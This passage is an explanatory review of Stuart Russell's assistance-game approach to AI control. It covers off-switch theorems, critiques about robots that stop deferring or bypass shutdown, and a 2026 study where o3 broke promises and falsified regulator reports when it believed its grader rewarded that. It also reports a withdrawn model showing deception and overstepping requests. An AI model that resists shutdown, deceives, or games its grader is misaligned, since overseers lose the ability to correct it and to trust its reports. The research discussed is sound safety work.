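Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which a program playing the human steered a robot around a map to show it which places were valuable. Going straight to the best spot taught the robot little about the rest of the map, so paths that also visited other good spots taught it more. Across 500 random sets of preferences, these more instructive paths did better on every measure. They also prove that the best pair of strategies is far easier to compute than in most games with private information, because θ is the only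 hidden information. The proof assumes that both players can be programmed, which they concede is not true of people.

### The off-switch game

The same team applied the idea to Turing's safeguard of turning off the power in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot has a plan that may or may not be good for the human. It can carry out the plan immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

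Suppose that, as far as Robbie knows, the plan's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie waits, Harriet allows a good plan and otherwise switches Robbie off. The plan has a 0.6 chance of being good, and a good plan is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. Robbie therefore does best to wait and leave the switch alone. The extra 8 over acting at once comes from the bad plans that Harriet stops.

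More generally, let U be the plan's value to the human. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

- E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), the expected gain from allowing good plans (18 in the example)
- E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0), the expected loss avoided by stopping bad ones (8 in the example)

Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the plan could turn out either good or bad. This is a case of an older result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can use it.

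The theorem assumes that the robot's only goal is the human's good, that the human always judges the plan correctly, and that waiting has no drawbacks. The human's decision whether to switch Robbie off must also depend on how good the plan is. If lightning were as likely to switch Robbie off during a good plan as during a bad one, Robbie would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

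If Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p, which beats acting at once only when p is below about 0.31. Robbie can tolerate that many mistakes because it is so unsure of the plan's value. If it knew that the plan was worth between 5 and 15, acting would still be worth 10 on average, but waiting would be worth 10(1 − p), so any chance of a mistake would be a reason to go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

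They also analyse a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive when the robot is less sure and when the human's choices follow the plan's value more closely.

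In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it easier to switch off but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model leaves out any other way of learning about U. A robot that had one might disable its switch, find out whether the plan was good, and then decide for itself.

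Russell's essay gives two further results. A robot playing an assistance game is, on average, no worse for people than having no robot, provided that its prior isn't badly wrong. It also tends to leave things alone when it is uncertain of their value. The ocean-cleaning machine in chapter 5 used up oxygen because its objective gave oxygen no weight. If it had assigned a substantial probability to people caring about the oxygen, it would have had a reason to ask first.

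### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Companies building chatbots relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this method rewards answers that fool the raters and gives a model little reason to ask what a user meant. Their team, which included Russell, built a much larger assistance game in the video game Minecraft.

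Only the human can see the blueprint of a house. The human and the assistant both move around an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, placing and breaking blocks. A block that brings the structure closer to the blueprint earns them a shared point, and one that takes it further away loses them a point. There are more than 10^400 possible goals.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks, a small version of the King Midas problem.

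Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan. Training requires a simulated human, and the team compared eight. Those trained only to earn reward predicted real players badly and built too fast. The team chose one that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions.

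With this simulated human, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as in the early training of a chatbot, built about 3 percent and saved the human only about four actions.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built some walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

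This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had doubted. It is much weaker evidence about control, because a block in Minecraft is either right or wrong and the assistant had no off switch. The team also did not compare assistance games with full training from human feedback, which is hard to apply to Minecraft.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the method could train language models. Chat messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant writing code might have to pass tests that the user can't see, so it would gain by looking for bugs the user had missed. But if the judge misunderstood the task, the assistant would learn to satisfy that misunderstanding.

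### Guarantees, and a limit on them

In chapter 8, Russell aims for AI that is *provably beneficial*, with a mathematical guarantee that people are better off with the machine than without it. The off-switch theorem describes what an ideal robot would do but doesn't explain how a real one could learn to do it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game.

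In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the total with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Checking every pair is impractical because there are 10^20 of them with just ten preferences and ten actions for each player. The new algorithms don't need to check them all, and they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues.

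The team also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equation between two classes of computational problem that nearly all experts think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant might do far better in a particular game. But it means that a machine with limited computing time can't guarantee the best possible help in every game.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the original game it has to infer what the human wants from behaviour. The human must also follow an algorithm. Preferences can change between rounds, but only in an order fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning faces fundamental limits without that condition. The guarantee therefore does not cover preferences that change in response to the assistant, which is what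 Russell fears from social media.

### Misuse, enfeeblement and regulation

In chapter 10, Russell asks what would remain to be done if his approach worked. A safe design doesn't stop a criminal from building an unsafe one, a point CNN (2023) also made about his call to rebuild AI on a new foundation. Russell admits that enforcement would be difficult, given how badly governments have done at containing malware. He hopes for something less drastic than the total bans on intelligent machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

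He also worries about *enfeeblement*, in which people depend on machines so heavily that they lose the ability to run their own civilisation. Each generation has had to learn what the previous one knew, and Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this. Once machines can do the work, the practical reason to learn disappears. E. M. Forster described such a society in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". Machines that satisfy preferences could still cause enfeeblement if people kept choosing a little more comfort over effort. Russell therefore thinks the remedy is mainly cultural, and that people will have to value their own independence and competence.

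In his essay on the problem of control, Russell expected researchers to agree on templates for safe designs first, so that governments would know what to require. He thought companies had good reason to accept strict standards early, since one failure could damage a whole industry. He presented the book's argument to a wider public in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, where he also argued for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

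After ChatGPT appeared, Russell wanted governments to act sooner. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause on more powerful models, and told a World Economic Forum podcast that regulation needed time to catch up. That July he testified to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, published by his centre). By September, when the book came out again with its new afterword, he was complaining that the industry had held off regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree...*, 2023).

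By 2026 Russell was president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and he no longer expected companies to restrain themselves. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* he says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. One chief executive told him that governments wouldn't act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best case. In February, in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Russell called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everybody's lives.

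Russell now wants governments to require proof of safety before release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading companies slow down. Russell objected in a *Guardian* article, which InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises. He wrote that a new airliner can't carry passengers until it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He acknowledged that Amodei also wanted safety certificates for models that reach certain levels of capability. In October he repeated his call for mandatory state certification, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). President Trump, meanwhile, opposed tighter regulation and dismissed fears of catastrophe as fake.

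Russell puts the tolerable risk of losing control of superintelligent machines at about one in 100 million a year. If losing control killed all eight billion people, that risk would equal an average of 80 deaths a year. He says some company heads estimate the risk at between one in ten and one in five.

The comparison with aircraft is persuasive about who should prove safety and to what standard, but less persuasive about how they could do it. Aircraft engineers have well-tested physics and decades of flight records. Russell told Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that "safe" is much harder to define for AI. Nobody could establish a risk of one in 100 million by testing a new kind of machine for a few months, so a certificate at that level would probably need the kind of proof he hopes for in chapter 8. The existing proofs cover idealised games, not the language models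 that companies sell. Applied strictly, his standard could keep powerful new models off the market for years. Russell accepts this, and argues that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after companies have invested trillions of dollars in it.

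## Doubts about the remedy among those who share the worry

Some of the hardest criticism of Russell's remedy comes from researchers who agree with him about the danger, including some from his own centre. They ask whether a machine that is uncertain about what people want would let people correct it, whether it could learn what people want by watching them, and whether anybody knows how to build such a machine with today's AI.

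### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that a robot unsure of its plan's value does best to wait and let the human decide. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that this protects people only if the robot's beliefs are sound. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.)

In the earlier example, Robbie thought its plan was equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60. Suppose a programming error gives it a prior of +5 to +60 instead, when the plan is really worth −40. Robbie now expects 32.5 from acting at once but only 32.5 × (1 − p) from waiting, where p is the chance that Harriet makes the wrong choice. As with the plan worth between 5 and 15, any chance of human error is a reason to go ahead, but here Harriet loses 40. If she reached for the switch, Robbie would treat that as a mistake.

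Carey's own example is a sign error in the reward function. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is always worth 1. One robot in ten has the sign reversed, so it expects 54 where the human would lose 50, and it takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She therefore loses 50 in one game out of twenty, which outweighs everything she can gain in the other nineteen.

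Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works.
- If they give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and so is useless.
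- If they pay it exactly what it would have earned by carrying on, it leaves the button alone only while avoiding it has some cost. Should the robot gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it will do so.

A shutdown button is meant for occasions when everything else has failed, so Carey thinks it shouldn't depend on the rest of the program being right. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks researchers could probably describe such a machine within the theory of assistance games, but doesn't do so himself.

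Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's work, raised the objection known as *fully updated deference*. Robbie defers to Harriet because she knows something about her preferences that it doesn't, but it could also learn this by watching her. Once it has learned all it can, her decisions give it no new information, and it no longer has a reason to let her overrule it. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such a machine has reason to consult people only about the colour.

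According to Rohin Shah, Russell's answer is that a machine should never assign zero probability to any possible preference. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones fail to explain what people do. Even a small probability can make a large difference. Suppose Robbie thinks there is one chance in a million that its plan is worth −40, and that Harriet judges wrongly 1 percent of the time. Each objection from her multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 99, so three objections bring them to about even, and Robbie drops the plan. If Robbie had started at zero, her objections would never have had any effect. But this calculation holds only if her mistakes are independent of each other and she gets to object at all, and a robot this confident would normally act before she had said anything.

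Shah thought both objections were worrying only if nobody could give the machine even a reasonable prior, and he called that "quite a strong claim". If the machine's beliefs were correct, by the time it had nothing left to learn it would know that people don't like to be killed. His practical concerns about Russell's answer were that the calculations might be too large for any computer and that it was unclear how the method would handle changing preferences.

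Russell's colleagues had also worked on errors like the one in Carey's example. In *Inverse Reward Design*, which Shah summarises, the robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. Suppose a robot trained to collect gold among dirt and grass comes across lava, to which its reward function gives no weight. Training included no lava, so the designers would have seen the same behaviour whatever weight they had given it. The robot therefore remains unsure how its designers value lava and, because it plans cautiously, goes round it. Shah notes that it would also go round a pot of gold if it had never seen one.

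Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, was less reassured than Shah. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019) he wrote that he couldn't see how Russell dealt with a machine that works out everything about a person and then stops accepting correction. He also thought the approach required designers to get one component after another right. For example, they would have to tell the machine which thing in the world is the person it serves before it had formed its own picture of that world. Turner preferred a machine that predicts how highly somebody would rate each action after long thought and takes the highest-rated one. He expected mistakes in those predictions to do less harm. A commenter replied that specifying what "after long thought" means might be just as hard.

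Shah is right that a machine with accurate beliefs isn't necessarily dangerous once it stops deferring to people. But people want an off switch mainly in case the machine's beliefs are wrong, and Russell's answer makes wrong beliefs less likely without ruling them out.

### When the machine knows more than people do

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), including Russell, showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine with correct beliefs and the right goal may still avoid being switched off. In their example, which the table retells with Harriet as the human and Robbie as the robot, Robbie has code that would delete files on Harriet's computer. Only Harriet knows which operating system she has, and only Robbie knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

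| Operating system | Code | Value of running it | If Robbie always waits | Under the best joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Old | 3 | 0 (Harriet says no) | 3 (Robbie runs it at once) |
| 1.0 | New | −5 | 0 (Harriet says no) | 0 (Robbie waits, Harriet says no) |
| 2.0 | Old | −1 | −1 (Harriet says yes) | −1 (Robbie runs it at once) |
| 2.0 | New | 5 | 5 (Harriet says yes) | 5 (Robbie waits, Harriet says yes) |
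| Average | | | 1 | 1.75 |

If Robbie always waits, Harriet can't tell which code she is being offered. With version 1.0 she says no, because 3 and −5 average −1. With version 2.0 she says yes. They do better if Robbie runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. Harriet can then tell that any code Robbie asks about is new.

Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a version of the game with three operating systems, Robbie the robot always defers to Harriet, the human, when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best strategy has Robbie run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the robot send her a few more messages can also make it defer less. A best strategy in which the robot always defers is guaranteed to exist only if it can tell her everything it has observed.

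Robbie's independence is good for Harriet in these examples because the game defines the payoff as what both of them want. Garber and colleagues point out that a real payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and then a machine that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff could do harm. They don't know how often such situations occur outside their examples. Even so, Harriet would have trouble telling whether a robot bypassed her because it knew more or because it was wrong.

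### Learning what people want from what they do

Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the source of information about preferences, but in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* he explains why behaviour is hard to interpret. The Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that guaranteed his defeat by AlphaGo, but it would be wrong to conclude that he wanted to lose. People are also nearly always in the middle of a larger plan. Shah gives the example of writing a newsletter without considering whether to become a fireman. A machine that treated each of his actions as a choice among everything he could have done would draw false conclusions about him.

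Preferences also conflict within one person. Someone may enjoy remembering an experience more than they enjoyed having it, and it is unclear which enjoyment a machine should promote. Preferences change too, and a machine meant to satisfy them might change them to make them easier to satisfy, as in Russell's social media example. One possible safeguard is for machines to learn which kinds of change people would accept. Russell also wants psychologists and neuroscientists to help work out how preferences produce behaviour.

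Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown in 2018 that watching people could never be enough by itself to learn what they want. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* treats behaviour as the product of what someone wants and how they go about getting it, both of which are unknown. If Harriet drinks coffee every morning, she may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may also hate it and always do the opposite of what would please her, or want nothing at all and drink out of habit. All three explanations predict her behaviour equally well, so watching her for longer won't help Robbie choose among them. Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some of the absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true one is probably more complicated, since human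 irrationality is intricate.

This weakens Russell's reply to Carey and Yudkowsky. A machine that gives every possible preference some probability can recover from a bad start only if the evidence favours the truth, and Harriet's behaviour is equally consistent with her loving coffee and with her hating it but perversely choosing it. People can infer each other's preferences because they assume that others are roughly like themselves and roughly sensible. Machines would need similar assumptions, and somebody has to choose them. Language models can learn many of these assumptions from human writing, which makes the problem look less hopeless in practice than in the proof.

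Perfectly rational behaviour can be ambiguous too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot may be unable to identify the human's goal when one action is best for two different goals. Harriet would walk to the kitchen for either tea or coffee, so Robbie can't tell which she wants from seeing her go there. She can help by choosing actions that reveal her goal, as she did with the paperclips and staples, provided Robbie expects her to.

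### Loyal robots and impartial robots

Russell devotes the rest of the chapter to the fact that there are billions of people. He rejects the simplest arrangement, in which each robot serves only its owner, because a robot loyal only to Harriet would steal for her if she didn't care about others. Making her liable would only teach the robot to avoid detection. Better laws wouldn't be enough either, because a very capable robot would find legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense that would be intolerable on a large scale. For example, if she were going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, it might make Ivan even later.

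A robot that cared equally about everyone would have the opposite fault. Harriet would come home wanting dinner and find that it had left for Somalia, where people needed it more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so companies wouldn't make one. Russell suggests giving the robot some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps depending on what she paid, and having society compensate her when it helps others.

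Robin Hanson replied in *Russell's Human Compatible* that any extra weight on Harriet could bring back the stealing and queue-jumping. If Robbie counts her time double, Robbie will jump a queue to save her 10 minutes even if this delays other people by 15 minutes in total, because her 10 minutes count as 20. But Hanson also thought Russell was picturing a world where only Harriet had an advanced robot. If nearly everybody had one, he argued, the others would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, so there would be no more cheating than if everyone had clever human servants. Shah made much the same point, though he thought the outcome would depend on whether AI makes it easier to break social norms or to catch people breaking them.

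Hanson's reply works best for misconduct that another robot can observe and that its owner has reason to stop. It works less well when the harm is spread thinly over thousands of people. Human servants also have scruples, and Russell thinks moral understanding is one reason people leave so many loopholes unused.

When one robot serves several people, they may also mislead it. Suppose Harriet values curry at 3 and pasta at 2, while Ivan values curry at 1 and pasta at 3. A robot that adds up their values will cook pasta, which scores 5 against 4. If Harriet pretends to value curry at 9, she gets curry. Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, noted in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such robots. Roughly, when there are more than two possible outcomes, every rule for combining people's wishes either lets one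 person dictate or sometimes rewards somebody for acting strategically. They found that the problem eases somewhat if people have to demonstrate their preferences by acting on them, because Harriet then has to live with any choice she makes to exaggerate hers.

Some philosophers and computer scientists think preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences record what people would choose but not why, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. Expected utility theory also gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for machines to follow, suited to each machine's social role, such as that of an assistant. Russell can answer part of this, since he counts everything a person cares about as a preference and is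 willing to consider giving less weight to motives such as envy. But so broad a definition makes preferences harder to infer from behaviour. Negotiated standards would also have gaps, so a machine that followed them would still have reason to be uncertain and to ask.

### Objectives that come from training

To Shah, Russell's argument seemed to suit a machine with separate, readable parts for beliefs, goals and plans, in which engineers could choose where to put uncertainty about preferences. Shah thought powerful AI might instead come from learning alone. Designers would then choose the training, but the machine might learn to pursue something other than what they had rewarded. Researchers call this mismatch the *inner alignment problem*.

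Russell had little to offer for controlling a highly intelligent machine that already exists. He wrote that this was fortunately not the task, and that if it were, "we would be toast." Companies have since built their most capable systems largely by training neural networks whose workings they understand only in part.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI tested whether a model given such training does what its developers intend or whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. The two are impossible to tell apart while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with opposite claims for each copy. In one set, the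 grader favoured a certain coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership favoured another; in the other set, the preferences were swapped. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a claim in its instructions as a test.

They applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, which aimed to raise its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an imaginary European law.

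The team then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

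The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained models to cheat on coding tests, and those models also preferred the grader's coding style more strongly than the originals did.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one training run and mostly short tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The result still supports Shah's doubt, since nobody at OpenAI meant to build a model that would break a promise to please a grader. It also supports Russell, because a grader's score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and the model learned to pursue the stand-in. An assistance game describes what a machine ought to pursue but doesn't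 ensure that a neural network trained to play it will pursue that. AssistanceZero avoids part of this problem by keeping its estimate of the goal separate from its planning, but it has only been tried in Minecraft.

Training chatbots on human feedback partly follows Russell's idea. Nobody writes down the full objective, and the machine learns what makes a good answer from human judgements. But in the usual version, engineers first train a model to predict people's ratings and then train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. In the second stage the predicted rating serves as a fixed objective, as in the standard model. In an assistance game, learning and acting continue together. Garber and colleagues note that this is why such a machine would ask questions and people would teach it. A chatbot may ask questions too, but only because raters liked answers that did so. Training with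 automated tests, as in much of o3's coding practice, is even further from an assistance game because no human takes part in the scoring.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time" (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, The Information).

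Russell added that he regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014. According to InternetUA, he said people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to see alignment as a job that engineers finish once, after which the machine runs by itself. The machine he proposes would keep checking with people, which is one of the things GPT-6.1 Astra failed to do.
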